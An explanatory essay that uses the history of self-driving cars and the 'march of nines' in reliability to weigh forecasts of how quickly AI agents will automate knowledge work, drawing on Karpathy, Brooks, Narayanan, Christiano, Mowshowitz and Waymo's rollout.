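# Self-driving cars and the "march of nines" as a precedent for AI automation

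## What driverless means and how reliability is counted in nines

In a self-driving car, software does the driver's job of steering, braking and tracking traffic, using cameras and other sensors. Researchers had such cars moving on roads in the 1980s, and by about 2014 the best could take a passenger around a town without a visible mistake. But robotaxis (cars that carry paying passengers under automated driving) did not reach many cities with nobody at the wheel until 2025 and 2026. By the end of June 2026, cars run by Waymo, which began as a project inside Google, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver.

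Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who led the self-driving work at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, calls the work in between a "march of nines", where each nine is a tenfold cut in the failure rate. He used the phrase in October 2025 in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He expects the same march for AI agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks with many steps. Judging that comparison requires careful definitions, because people call a car "self-driving" under several quite different arrangements.

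### Who is driving

The usual vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard that sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance, in which the software steers, controls the speed, or does both while a human watches the road and corrects the software. At Level 3, the software does all of the driving under set conditions, but someone in the car must be ready to take over within seconds of a request. Level 4 needs no such person. If something breaks, the system itself brings the car to a stable stop, which engineers call a minimal risk condition. The driverless services of 2026 are Level 4. Level 5 is the same as Level 4 but without limits on where and when the car can drive itself.

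A level describes the role that the designers intended for the human, and it is no grade for driving skill. A driver who ignores the road while cruise control is running is still the driver, in SAE International's own example. So a very good driver-assistance system can take its owner across town for weeks without a correction and remain at Level 2, since the owner is still responsible and nobody has found out what would happen without one. (The standard's committee put "self-driving" on its list of deprecated terms for reasons of this sort, with little effect on how people talk.)

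Testing comes between driver assistance and driverless service. In California, a company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to run a commercial service. The safety driver is an employee who sits in the driver's seat, supervises the software and can take over at once. For ordinary cars, each testing phase must cover at least 50,000 miles, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) release *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the new rules, allows members of the public to ride in a test car if the company doesn't charge them.

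Some firms have moved the employee out of the driver's seat and into another, as a safety monitor with some means of stopping the car. The monitor can still catch a mistake before it causes a crash, so these rides don't show how the software would have done alone, even if the empty driver's seat looks more advanced to onlookers. Operation is driverless when nobody in the car could take over, which Waymo calls "rider-only".

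Every Level 4 car also has an operating domain (in full, operational design domain), meaning the streets, speeds, weather and hours for which its engineers designed it. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that runs only inside a military base, by day, at no more than 25 mph. Any claim about reliability should include the domain, because a company can raise its success rate without changing the software by keeping its cars off the road in heavy rain.

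A human may still be involved when the driver's seat is empty. In remote assistance, a person elsewhere supplies information or advice when the software cannot handle a situation. SAE International gives the example of a car that stops because an object in its lane appears too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, recognises an empty bag and instructs the car to proceed, while the software does all the steering and braking throughout. AVSC (2023), an industry consortium on automated-vehicle safety, likewise specifies that assistance comes "without direct control of the vehicle". In remote driving, the distant person steers and brakes in real time, which SAE International does not count as driving automation.

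This affects how successes are counted. If the bag trip ends at the right address, the passenger will call it a success, but someone who wants to know whether the software can work unattended should call it a failure. Both judgments are reasonable, and they could produce very different success rates for the same fleet.

Companies testing self-driving cars long counted disengagements, the moments when a human takes over from the software or the software hands over control. California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* required firms to record one when the technology failed or when the test driver had to take control for safety. The state dropped the requirement in 2026. The counts had included precautionary and routine takeovers and, according to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, gave no "meaningful safety insights". A nervous test driver who took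 over early also made the software look worse than a relaxed one did. Firms must now report the takeovers that follow a malfunction serious enough to stop the system from driving reliably.

### Demonstrations before 2015

Carnegie Mellon University had a truck driving itself on roads in 1986. DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency, ran the most public tests of the following decades as races. In the first, across the Mojave Desert in 2004, no vehicle got further than eight miles along a course of about 140 miles. A year later five vehicles finished a desert course of similar length. In 2007 six teams completed a course on the streets of a disused air base, where their vehicles had to follow traffic rules and drive among other moving cars. Google hired engineers from these teams when it began its project in 2009.

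Karpathy rode in one of that project's cars around Palo Alto in "2014 or something like that", because a friend worked there. He recalls the drive as perfect, and he thought at the time that the technology was very close. But one short ride is weak evidence of reliability. Software that needed a human to take over every 100 miles on average would still complete a ten-mile ride without help about nine times in ten.

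Google's figures for those months suggest that the cars were better than that, but still a long way from ready. eWeek reported that Google's test drivers had to take immediate control once every 785 miles in the last quarter of 2014, and once every 5,318 miles in November 2015. At the earlier rate, roughly 99 out of 100 ten-mile rides would have passed without a takeover. Google's first report to California, which covered September 2014 to November 2015, listed 272 failures that the technology detected in itself and 69 occasions when the test driver chose to step in, according to Automotive Fleet. Many of those 341 events would presumably have caused no harm. But a passenger on any one afternoon would almost certainly not have seen one, and so could not have told a car that needed help every 785 miles from one that could safely drive unsupervised.

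### Counting in nines

The word "nine" comes from writing success rates as percentages. A system that succeeds 90% of the time has one nine, one that succeeds 99% of the time has two, and one that succeeds 99.9% of the time has three. A system that fails in a share *p* of its attempts has −log₁₀(*p*) nines, so reducing the failure rate adds log₁₀(old rate ÷ new rate) nines. Halving the failure rate adds about 0.3 nines, and Google's improvement from 785 to 5,318 miles between failures added about 0.8, assuming the cars drove in similar conditions in both periods, which is not certain.

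A reliability percentage has no definite meaning until we define an attempt. A car that is "99% reliable" fails on average once every 100 miles if each mile is an attempt, and once every 500 miles if each five-mile trip is. If each year is an attempt, and the car covers 13,000 miles a year (about what an American driver does), it fails once every 1.3 million miles. The first and last cases differ by more than four nines in reliability per mile.

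Patel, raising a common objection with Karpathy, said that a human makes a mistake every 400,000 miles or every seven years. Those two figures agree only for someone who drives about 57,000 miles a year. At 13,000 miles a year, driving 400,000 miles takes about 31 years.

The trip is the natural unit for measuring a robotaxi's reliability, since passengers buy trips. For five-mile trips, the nines work out as follows.

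| Trips completed | Nines | Miles between failures | Time between failures, at two trips a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 50 | 5 days |
| 99% | 2 | 500 | 7 weeks |
| 99.9% | 3 | 5,000 | 16 months |
| 99.99% | 4 | 50,000 | 14 years |
| 99.999% | 5 | 500,000 | 137 years |

A passenger might be content with three or four nines, but the operator has to deal with failures across the whole fleet. A thousand cars that each drive 100 miles a day cover 100,000 miles, so at four nines the company has two failed trips to deal with every day.

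Waymo publishes a benchmark for human drivers, their crash rate adjusted to the places and kinds of road where its own cars run. For crashes with any reported injury, the benchmark is 3.77 per million miles, or one in about 265,000 miles. The 90% car in the top row fails every 50 miles, so human drivers go about 5,300 times as far between injury crashes as the car goes between failures, a gap of 3.7 nines.

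This calculation gives only a rough sense of scale, because failed trips and injury crashes are different kinds of failure. A trip may fail because the car has stopped behind an empty bag and someone has to collect the passenger. An injury crash is any crash in which someone is hurt, regardless of who was at fault. Most failed trips involve no collision, so a car could be as safe as a human driver long before it had gained 3.7 nines in completed trips. It could also complete nearly every trip and still be dangerous.

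The number of nines a car falls short also depends on which human failure it is compared with. On Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have a crash with a serious injury or a death about once in 4.8 million miles (0.21 per million), which would put the 90% car five nines short. Location matters less. Human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles on the Phoenix benchmark and 6.71 on the San Francisco one, a difference of half a nine.

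### Rare cases

Adding nines is hard because a car can fail in so many ways. After engineers fix the early problems, most of the remaining failures come from situations that are each rare, such as an empty bag on the road, unannounced roadworks, or a person standing in the street and waving traffic on.

A hypothetical example shows how rare failures slow progress. Suppose a car has one kind of failure that occurs every 1,000 miles, ten kinds that each occur every 10,000 miles, a hundred that each occur every 100,000, and a thousand that each occur every million. Each group adds one failure per 1,000 miles, so the car fails every 250 miles. If engineers fix the most common kind, the car fails every 333 miles. Fixing the next ten raises that to 500 miles, and fixing the next hundred raises it to 1,000. After these 111 repairs, the failure rate has dropped by a factor of four, which is 0.6 of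 a nine. Completing that nine takes another 600 repairs, each for a kind of failure that occurs once in a million miles.

The example requires so many repairs because it makes each rarer group ten times as large as the one before. If each group were only twice as large, the first repair would remove four-fifths of all failures. A single repair can also fix many kinds of failure if the software learns something general about people who wave at traffic instead of a rule for one street corner. Karpathy's "pockets of behavior that need patching" are closer to the version with 711 repairs. Only evidence from real driving can show which version is more accurate.

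In either version, the rarer a case is, the more driving it takes to find. A failure that happens once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of not appearing in the first million, and a company needs to drive about three million miles to have a 95% chance of encountering it at least once. One car driven 13,000 miles a year would take 77 years to cover the first million. A large fleet finds rare cases much sooner. Over Waymo's 271.3 million rider-only miles, a once-in-a-million-miles case should have occurred about 270 times, and a once-in-100-million-miles case about three times.

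## The case that AI automation will take as long as self-driving cars did

Karpathy attributes the long wait after his perfect ride in Palo Alto to engineers working through rare failures, and he expects AI agents to take similarly long. In 2025 this put him at odds with much of the AI industry. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had called 2025 "the year of AI agents", but Karpathy told Patel that people should expect a decade of agents instead. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, expected systems "better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027, according to Roytburg (2025), in *Did an OpenAI cofounder just pop the AI bubble?*

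He had in mind an agent that could take work off his hands, as an employee or an intern would. He said the agents of October 2025 could not do this. They "just don't work", in his words, because they forgot what people told them, couldn't operate a computer properly and weren't intelligent enough. Yet he used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex every day and called such agents "extremely impressive". His complaint was about how much work remained after a good demonstration.

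### Why 90% is a long way from finished

"Every single nine is the same amount of work," Karpathy said. By this rule, if a product needs five nines, or 99.999% reliability, a demonstration that works 90% of the time represents only one-fifth of the work, though it looks nine-tenths finished. The next nine will add nine percentage points of reliability, and the last will add less than a hundredth of a point for the same effort.

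The rule is fairly optimistic, since it implies that a fixed amount of effort always cuts the failure rate by the same factor. When the remaining failures are rare, the same effort can achieve less. The hypothetical car, for example, needed 600 of its 711 repairs to gain the last 0.4 of a nine.

Karpathy's five years at Tesla brought "maybe three nines or two nines", or one nine every 20 to 30 months. If agents had one nine in 2025 and needed five, the remaining four would take about seven to ten years at that pace. If they needed only three, the remaining two would take three to five years. Karpathy didn't do this calculation. When Patel asked why he expected a decade, and not one year or fifty, he cited his 15 years of seeing how people's AI predictions turned out, and said "it just feels like a decade to me". In a post after the interview, quoted by Roytburg, Karpathy called ten years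 "a very bullish timeline" for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can).

### The premises

With his remarks on software added, the argument goes like this:

1. Good demonstrations of self-driving came a decade or more before a dependable product.
2. Rare failures caused the delay, and each nine took as much work as the one before.
3. Mistakes in valuable knowledge work can be as costly as mistakes in driving, so agents need many nines too.
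4. General AI models do not let anyone skip that work.

So agents that impressed people in 2025 will need about a decade, not a year, before anyone can rely on them unattended.

The length of the delay depends on which demonstration we count from and what we count as finished. Driverless service reached many cities about 39 years after Carnegie Mellon's truck first drove itself, and about 11 years after Karpathy's ride. Karpathy objected when Patel said that self-driving had taken a decade, because he counts the job as finished only when people no longer need a driving licence. In his view, the cars of October 2025 were too few and too expensive to run, and they still relied on remote staff.

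The starting point for agents is just as unclear. Before leaving OpenAI in 2017, Karpathy worked on an agent that used a keyboard and mouse to operate web pages. He now thinks this was far too early, because such an agent needs a language model and none was good enough yet. The coding agents of 2025 are probably a better match for the car that drove him around Palo Alto, since the earlier project never succeeded. If that project counts as the first demonstration, agents were nearly a decade along by 2026.

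The claim that rare failures caused the delay is supported by the testimony of Karpathy, who ran one of the largest self-driving programmes and saw it gain several nines. His testimony is good evidence that the work took a long time. It is much weaker evidence that every nine takes the same amount of work, since he was generalising from two or three nines at one company and wasn't sure how many there had been. He also thought engineering was only part of the problem, and brought up law, insurance and public opinion. He wondered what the equivalent of people putting traffic cones on Waymo's cars would be for agents.

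Software failures can do serious harm. Karpathy's example was a mistake in a live service's code that creates a security hole and leaks the Social Security numbers of hundreds of millions of people. A car crash hurts the people at the scene, but in software, he said, "it's almost unbounded how terrible something could be". Patel added that an agent writes code constantly, so it would reach the kind of mistake a human makes once in seven years much sooner. At a hundred times a programmer's speed, for instance, it would take about 26 days.

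We can only guess how much other work is like this. Karpathy himself said that many jobs are not, and he exempted "vibe coding", his term for letting a model write software while paying little attention to the code. An agent that drafts birthday invitations could be useful even if it succeeded only 90% of the time.

The premise about general models is the most speculative. Patel objected that today's models already have the perception and common sense that self-driving engineers had to build. Karpathy answered that he didn't know "how much we're getting for free" and that the models were "still pretty fallible". But he agreed that they were more general than driving software, and suggested that a special-purpose system might be harder to build because it cannot develop from something larger. He conceded more about how fast agents would spread, saying that "bits are a million times easier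 than anything that touches the physical world".

Even if all four premises are true, they imply a decade only if agents also gain nines about as fast as cars did. Karpathy's rule is about the amount of work, so the time depends on how fast companies do it. If AI companies can do that work five times faster than Tesla did, because they have more money or can test an agent without putting it on a road, the seven to ten years become two or less.

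Some people go further than Karpathy and treat driving as a test of AI in general. They argue that if AI that could do most human jobs were close, somebody would have used it to solve driving by now, given how much money and data companies have already put into the problem. They overlook that a car's software has to react almost at once, which limits how large a model it can use, whereas an agent writing a report can take several minutes. Patel made the point about reaction time in the interview, and Karpathy thought it "roughly right", though he expected agents serving huge numbers of people to face some speed limits too.

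### Brooks and Narayanan on slow adoption

On 1 January 2018, Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has worked in AI since 1976, published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. He believes many readers found them very pessimistic at the time. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that the predictions had held up well but that he had been "a little too optimistic".

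Brooks thinks people go wrong because they expect research, hype, large-scale deployment and economic change to move at the same speed. His favourite example of fast deployment is SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, which went from 46 total launches to 582 in eight years. That is growth of about 38% a year, at which a tenfold increase takes about seven years. Electric cars have spread more slowly. Brooks reports in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that they made up less than 8.5% of US car sales in 2025, although anyone could buy one that worked. Both examples are better evidence about robotaxis than about office work, because companies have to manufacture every rocket and car but can copy a software agent as soon as they have the computers to run it.

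His record also depends on what counts as driverless. In the summer of 2026 he declared early that he had been right to predict that driverless taxis would not reach as many as 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. Waymo had served five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, and he couldn't see how it would get from ten to fifty in 2027. He had relaxed his definition of driverless for this prediction to include cars that a remote worker can help, which made the prediction easier to refute.

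But he also predicted that no driverless taxi in a major US city would let riders freely choose their pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even within a restricted area. He still lists that prediction as open, though Waymo has arguably already refuted it under the relaxed definition.

Brooks expects companies to spend the years to 2036 surrounding language models with "lots of mechanism to keep them boxed in", most of it not yet invented. His first experience with OpenAI's ChatGPT illustrates the need for such controls. When he was adapting a program to Apple's new chips, it gave him detailed instructions for using library functions that did not exist. Adding these controls resembles a march of nines, but the work goes into what is built around the model for each use. Brooks doubts that more training will necessarily help. He credits coding assistants with "real progress", though in what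 he calls a narrow field.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a version of the argument that doesn't depend on nines. Their "AI as Normal Technology" argument compares AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the economy because people and organisations had to adapt to them. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine-learning conference in July 2026, Narayanan (2026) argued that no milestone in a lab will "suddenly put us all out of work", although he expects future jobs to be radically different. If he is right, automation would be gradual even if a company built a perfectly reliable agent tomorrow.

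Narayanan says his framework holds unless the trend breaks, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their own successors. Nothing comparable happened with self-driving cars, so we can't use their history to estimate how likely such a break is.

### What Karpathy has said since the interview

Karpathy changed his mind about coding agents within three months. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* reports that in November 2025 he wrote about 80% of his code by hand and left 20% to agents, and that by December the proportions had reversed. He wrote in a February 2026 post that "coding agents basically didn't work before December and basically work since", with "a number of asterisks" (quoted in Willison, 2026). He described giving an agent a task in plain English and having a working dashboard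 for analysing video 30 minutes later, which he said would have been a weekend project three months earlier (The Decoder, *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*).

The asterisks are important, though. In January Karpathy had warned anyone whose code mattered to "watch them like a hawk". The agents made wrong assumptions and built on them without checking, and they might write 1,000 lines where 100 would do. Supervising them this way resembles using driver assistance, because a human is still responsible for the result. An agent can be very useful with supervision and still be several nines short of working unattended. It also falls far short of the employee he described in October, who would remember instructions and handle all kinds of computer work.

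Karpathy's account makes a decade look less likely, because he said the change came "not gradually and over time" but specifically in December. Steady progress can feel sudden, however. Suppose a task has 20 steps and an agent must get every one right. At 95% reliability per step, it finishes 36% of its tasks, and at 99% it finishes 82%. That is a gain of only 0.7 nines per step, but it could turn a nuisance into a tool that someone uses all day. So Karpathy may have noticed when agents became worth using, after a long period of ordinary improvement.

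The kind of improvement he described is harder to fit with his argument. He credited the models' higher quality, coherence over long tasks and tenacity. These broad abilities sound little like the "pockets of behavior that need patching" from the interview. If one better model can remove many kinds of failure at once, his premise about general models is weaker than it seemed in October.

Coding may be a special case, because a computer can run a program and test it. Karpathy's talk at an event hosted by the investment firm Sequoia in April 2026 suggests this. According to the *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, he said that language models automate what people can verify, and that their intelligence is "jagged", meaning strong on some tasks and weak on others that look similar. (He had a language model write the summary, then read it and found no "glaring mistakes".) He also called the models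 "a new programmable layer for digital work", according to *Why Anthropic hired OpenAI co-founder and Software 3.0 proponent Karpathy* (Buntz, 2026). At the same event, Sequoia's Sonya Huang declared 2026 the year of agents, according to the firm's *AI Ascent 2026*.

On 19 May 2026 Karpathy announced that he had joined Anthropic. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Hires OpenAI Co-Founder Andrej Karpathy in Major Talent Win* (2026), his job is to build a team that uses Claude to speed up research on pretraining, the large-scale training that gives Claude its core abilities. He now works for a company that sells agents, but he did not when he gave the interview or wrote the posts about December. If his team succeeds, it will bring closer the kind of self-improvement that Narayanan treats as an exception.

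## The case that AI automation will move faster than self-driving cars did

Karpathy's forecast depends on AI agents being slowed by the same things that slowed self-driving cars. In the interview, Patel suggested several reasons they might not be, and Karpathy accepted more of them than might be expected of someone who forecasts a decade. Other critics of the comparison go further. Some think agents need fewer nines than cars, and others think agents will reach the same nines much sooner.

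### Mistakes that someone can catch

Patel said people often explain the slow progress of self-driving by the harm a failure can do. But in most jobs, someone can notice a bad draft and fix it before it does any harm. If so, people who expect AI automation to be slow are wrong to assume that mistakes in valuable knowledge work are as harmful as mistakes on the road.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2023), in *self driving car bets*, defends this position even though he lost money by being too optimistic about cars. In 2016 he bet at even odds that self-driving ride services would be available in ten US cities by July 2023, and he later made about a dozen such bets. He still thinks it is "overindexing on a single example" to conclude that reliability will hold AI back everywhere. He argues that most minutes of driving are easy, and that driving well depends mostly on avoiding mistakes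 in the rare hard ones. Few other jobs are like that, even for humans. Software engineers can think about their code and write tests for it, whereas drivers make a long series of snap judgments with no chance to check them.

Checking an agent's work can make the results much more reliable, even if the agent itself doesn't improve. Suppose an agent gets 90% of its tasks right, and a test catches nine in ten of its mistakes and sends them back for another try. Only about 1% of the finished work will be wrong, so the test has added about one nine. A test that catches 99% of the mistakes adds about two. But the test has to find mistakes the agent would miss. If an agent misunderstands a request and then writes its own tests, its program may pass all of them and still not do what was requested.

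Karpathy exempted many jobs from the comparison with driving, but not production software. He thought software engineering was even harder than driving in one respect, because driving is only one of the thousands of things people do, while software has "more surface area", and so presumably more kinds of rare failure. But a company can give an agent only the safe tasks and leave the rest to people, whereas a self-driving car has to handle whatever comes up on its route.

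In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), a conversation with the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, Narayanan also said that how much harm an error could do explained much of the difference between where agents worked well and where they didn't. He found research tools such as OpenAI's Deep Research more useful than agents that shop on the web, because a research tool produces text and doesn't take actions that could do harm.

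We could test who is right by looking at how companies use agents that still fail one task in a hundred. If companies let these agents finish valuable work without human review and lose little as a result, that work never needed 99.999% reliability. Karpathy's premise looks much more plausible if they have to keep a reviewer on every task.

### What a general model already knows

Patel suggested that language models already have the perception and common sense that driving teams had to build. If so, bringing AI into a new line of work should be like bringing a working self-driving car to a new city, "which is hard but not like a 10-year-long task". This contradicts the premise that the work is still necessary even with general models.

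Karpathy was not persuaded that the models gave us "magical generalization completely out of the box". The new-city comparison also makes it look somewhat too easy for agents to take on new kinds of work. Phoenix and Atlanta both have lanes, traffic lights and pedestrians, but it is less clear how much of a good programmer's knowledge applies to settling an insurance claim.

How long agents take to learn a second job would be good evidence on this question. If they become reliable programmers after several years and reliable bookkeepers a few months later, Patel is right. If bookkeeping takes just as long, their general ability has saved very little time.

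Cotra and Narayanan discussed a similar test. Narayanan believes the outside world sets a speed limit on AI, because agents have to learn to handle rare cases by doing real tasks inside real organisations. Cotra asked what he would think if training on games, code and simulations carried over to messier tasks such as booking flights. He replied that significant generalisation of this kind would be "very much a point against the speed limit thesis". Cotra pointed out that this is hard for outsiders to measure because they don't know what the models were trained on.

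The Second Thoughts blog post *Lab vs. Life* contrasts the two pictures of progress behind this disagreement. In *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation in a research lab. In "AI as Normal Technology", inventors depend on feedback from products and their users, as in Waymo's 20-year development. The history of self-driving is a good guide to AI agents only if agents also have to learn most of what they need outside the lab.

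Waymo agrees with Karpathy about self-driving cars. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs its onboard software, said that deploying them safely at scale takes more than better AI, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). He has a commercial reason to say so, since Waymo's newer rivals hope that better models will let them skip the years of work Waymo put in. If one of them goes from its first road tests to driverless service in many cities within two or three years, that will show that a shortcut exists.

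### Small computers and quick decisions

A self-driving car's models have to be small because they run on a computer in the car and must respond quickly. At 30 mph, the car covers 44 feet every second. Patel assumed these models had only tens of millions of parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training. Language models are thousands of times larger.

A commenter on Christiano's post estimated how much range a Tesla would lose by running a bigger model. The car's self-driving chip draws about 36 watts, which over ten hours of driving uses less than 1% of a 55 kWh battery. Ten times as much computing would take about 6% of the car's range, and a hundred times as much would take about 65%. Companies have improved language models largely by making them bigger, but Tesla's engineers could not make their model much bigger.

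Yarrow Bouchard (2023), in *If AGI is imminent, why can't I hail a robotaxi?*, rated this objection the most plausible of six to the driving comparison, and credited it to the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Bouchard, who is sceptical that AGI is close, wondered why Tesla didn't fill the boot of a car with processors to see if that worked. This is a good question, because Tesla would not need to sell such a car to learn whether model size was holding it back.

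If small models did hold cars back, agents may still need as many nines as cars did, but each nine may take less work because developers can use bigger models or let them run longer. Cotra suggested that a small team could test this by building an agent that checks everything three times and plans a wedding reliably, even if it is too slow and expensive to sell. Narayanan said that would be "super convincing", since he didn't expect cost to be a barrier for long. But he had seen nothing to suggest that more computing alone could make the agents of the time reliable.

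### Copies instead of cars

A robotaxi company has to buy more cars to carry more passengers, while an AI company can run more copies of a model it already has. Patel pointed out that the AI company can spread the cost of training over all of those copies. Karpathy accepted this too, and said he expected industry to adopt agents much faster than it adopted self-driving cars.

This was probably his most important concession, though it has nothing to do with reliability. Some of the time between the first good rides and driverless service in many cities went into building and equipping cars, so manufacturing explains part of the decade-long gap in the slow view's first premise. Agents could need just as much engineering and still reach most of their users years sooner.

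Karpathy did not concede that agents would avoid the other delays. He raised law, insurance and public opinion, and asked what the agents' equivalent would be of the remote worker "who's hidden away". An agent service that depended on such workers would lose much of the cost advantage Patel described, because a company can't copy its staff the way it can copy a model. The company also needs computers to run the copies. When Patel asked whether companies were building too many data centres, Karpathy recalled the railways and the telecoms bubble of the 1990s, but he expected people to use all the computing power under construction.

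Suppose an agent learns to do a job reliably at one firm. If most similar firms are using it within a year, cheap copying has sped up adoption. If they take ten years even though the agent is cheap and works well, the delay comes from the organisations, as Narayanan would expect.

### Whether the nines will come faster

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, called a decade "an eternity" for making agents work. He agreed that it was premature to call 2025 the year of agents, and suggested 2026 instead. (He writes a newsletter on AI and responded to the interview almost point by point.)

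Mowshowitz disagrees with Karpathy mainly about the pace of research. Karpathy expected AI to keep improving at about its past rate, with advances needed in data, hardware and algorithms all at once. Mowshowitz thinks developers can make up for a weakness in one area by pushing harder in the others. He also thinks progress will accelerate, because investment has been huge and AI already helps researchers build better AI. He found it "rather crazy" to expect the ten years after 2025 to resemble the ten before.

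Mowshowitz could accept that every nine takes the same amount of work and still reject the decade-long timeline. If agents need four more nines and each takes two years at the present pace, the work will take eight years at that pace. It will take about six years if developers get through 10% more work each year than the year before, and about three if they double their output every year.

More researchers and computers will not help much, however, if the delay comes from waiting for rare failures to appear. Failures in self-driving cars take a long time to find because engineers can't let the cars crash. Bouchard, again crediting Kokotajlo, lists this as another possible difference, since language models can learn by trial and error. An agent can fail at programming exercises thousands of times without hurting anyone. But Bouchard considers the argument only somewhat plausible, because Tesla's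 driver-assistance software also makes mistakes that its drivers correct. Much office work also involves customers or suppliers who would not tolerate thousands of failures.

Testing AI on the same tasks every year would show whether Mowshowitz is right about the pace. If each tenfold cut in failures takes less time than the one before, Karpathy's experience at Tesla is a poor guide to when AI automation will arrive, even if he is right about how much work each cut requires.

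Karpathy also based his estimate of a decade on 15 years of watching people make wrong predictions about AI. But Christiano remembers that almost everyone he spoke to thought his even odds on self-driving cars were too optimistic, and that the three people he knew who worked on self-driving said those odds seemed crazy. On AI, by contrast, the researchers he most respected tended to think his forecast was too low. In 2023 he gave a 30% chance that by July 2033 there would be AI with as much economic impact as cheap simulations of human experts. So the delay in self-driving doesn't clearly show that insiders were too hopeful, and it gives us less reason to discount what AI researchers expect now. Christiano did learn from the bets that there is a "big gap" between pretty good and good enough, which he expects throughout machine learning.

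### A long wait and then a rapid spread

The same reasons self-driving took so long also suggest that years of steady progress may produce almost no business, followed by a great deal of it. A robotaxi with a safety driver costs more to run than an ordinary taxi, because the company pays for the driver as well as the equipment. When the car becomes reliable enough to go without a safety driver, the cost drops all at once.

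Karpathy called the self-driving deployments of 2025 "pretty minimal", and Mowshowitz agreed that they were too small to affect economic statistics. He expected Waymo to have about 0.5% of American taxi rides by the end of that year. But he compared self-driving cars to Covid-19 in January 2020, when there were still few cases but the number was growing exponentially. On this view, we can't infer much from the small number of cars about how soon there will be many.

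The website Human Progress expects driverless cars to follow an S-curve, in which adoption grows slowly for a long time, then quickly, then levels off as the market fills up. It estimates that people make about 20 billion car trips a week worldwide, 20,000 times the million rides a week that Waymo hopes to reach by the end of 2026. Growing from a million rides to 20 billion would take about six years if rides increased fivefold each year, or about 14 if they doubled. Waymo's growth slowed from fivefold a year to twofold within two years, which Human Progress attributes to a shortage of cars. If that is the reason, AI agents might keep growing at the faster rate for longer, since a company can copy them.

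Crossing the threshold does not guarantee steep growth, though. The comments on Christiano's post include delivery figures for Starship, whose small driverless robots carry groceries along pavements. Its total deliveries rose from 100,000 to 500,000 in the ten months to June 2020. Its monthly average then rose only modestly, from about 94,000 between June 2020 and October 2021 to 111,000 over the following year and a half.

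The reliability threshold for agents will also differ from job to job. If jobs were spread evenly between those that need one nine and those that need five, and agents gained a nine every two years, only a quarter of the jobs would come within reach in any two years, and the whole process would take eight. Agents might still take over each job very quickly once they were reliable enough for it, so the change would be sudden within each trade but gradual across the economy. The overall pace will therefore depend as much on whether unattended agents take over many trades in the same year or one after another as on how fast they spread within each trade.

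## Waymo's path from test drives to driverless service in many cities

Waymo took five years to get from its first ride with nobody at the wheel to a driverless service open to the public. It took almost four and a half more years to open in three more cities, then added about eleven in the next 20 months. The acceleration came partly from better software and partly from Waymo's choice of cities and the number of cars it could put in them.

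### From one passenger to a public service

In October 2015, Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, rode alone through a neighbourhood in Austin, Texas, in a small driverless Google prototype with no steering wheel or pedals. Google had picked the streets and the time of day, and the prototype's top speed was 25 mph. To let passengers choose their own trips, Google needed software that could handle every street in an area at any hour.

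Google turned the project into a separate company, Waymo, in December 2016. In autumn 2017, Waymo began running minivans with no one in the driver's seat in part of Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix with wide, straight streets and little rain. At first the only passengers were Waymo employees, and most of the fleet still had safety drivers.

Waymo launched a paid service around Phoenix in December 2018, a year after its first driverless tests, but the cars still had safety drivers. The customers were a few hundred people from an earlier trial. Local residents had complained to reporters that the cars hesitated before turning left across traffic.

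Waymo removed its safety drivers slowly. From the start of 2019 to September 2020, its cars drove about 65,000 miles with nobody at the wheel, compared with roughly six million supervised miles in 2019 alone. Supervised driving helped find failures, but whenever a safety driver took over, engineers had to simulate what the car would have done otherwise. In October 2020, Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in about 50 square miles of the Phoenix suburbs.

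### How Waymo prepares a new area

Each Waymo car has three kinds of sensor. Lidar measures distance by timing the return of laser pulses, and it works day or night. Radar does the same with radio waves, measures speed directly and works better in rain and fog. Cameras detect colour and writing, which the car needs for traffic lights and signs. These sensors tend to fail in different conditions, so one can often make up for another. They also add to the cost of the car, and Waymo cut the cameras from 29 to 13 and the lidars from five to four between the fifth and sixth generations of its system.

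Before the software drives in a new area, Waymo's staff drive the streets themselves and build a detailed three-dimensional map of the lanes, kerbs, crossings and signs. The car works out its position by matching its sensor readings to the map. The map also shows junctions before the sensors can detect them, so the software can focus on whatever moves or has changed. But people have to keep the map up to date, and it doesn't help with a lane that a road crew closed an hour ago.

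Waymo starts with a small operating domain and widens it in steps. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, describes closed-course trials followed by phased testing on public roads. In a typical city, employees first supervise from the driver's seat, then ride as passengers with that seat empty, and then members of the public can ride. In Austin, for example, Google employees had joined Waymo's own staff as passengers by August 2024, about seven months before the service opened there (Fortune, 2024). Waymo usually admits the public in stages too. When it opened in four cities in early 2026, it first invited selected users of its app (TechCentral.ie, 2026).

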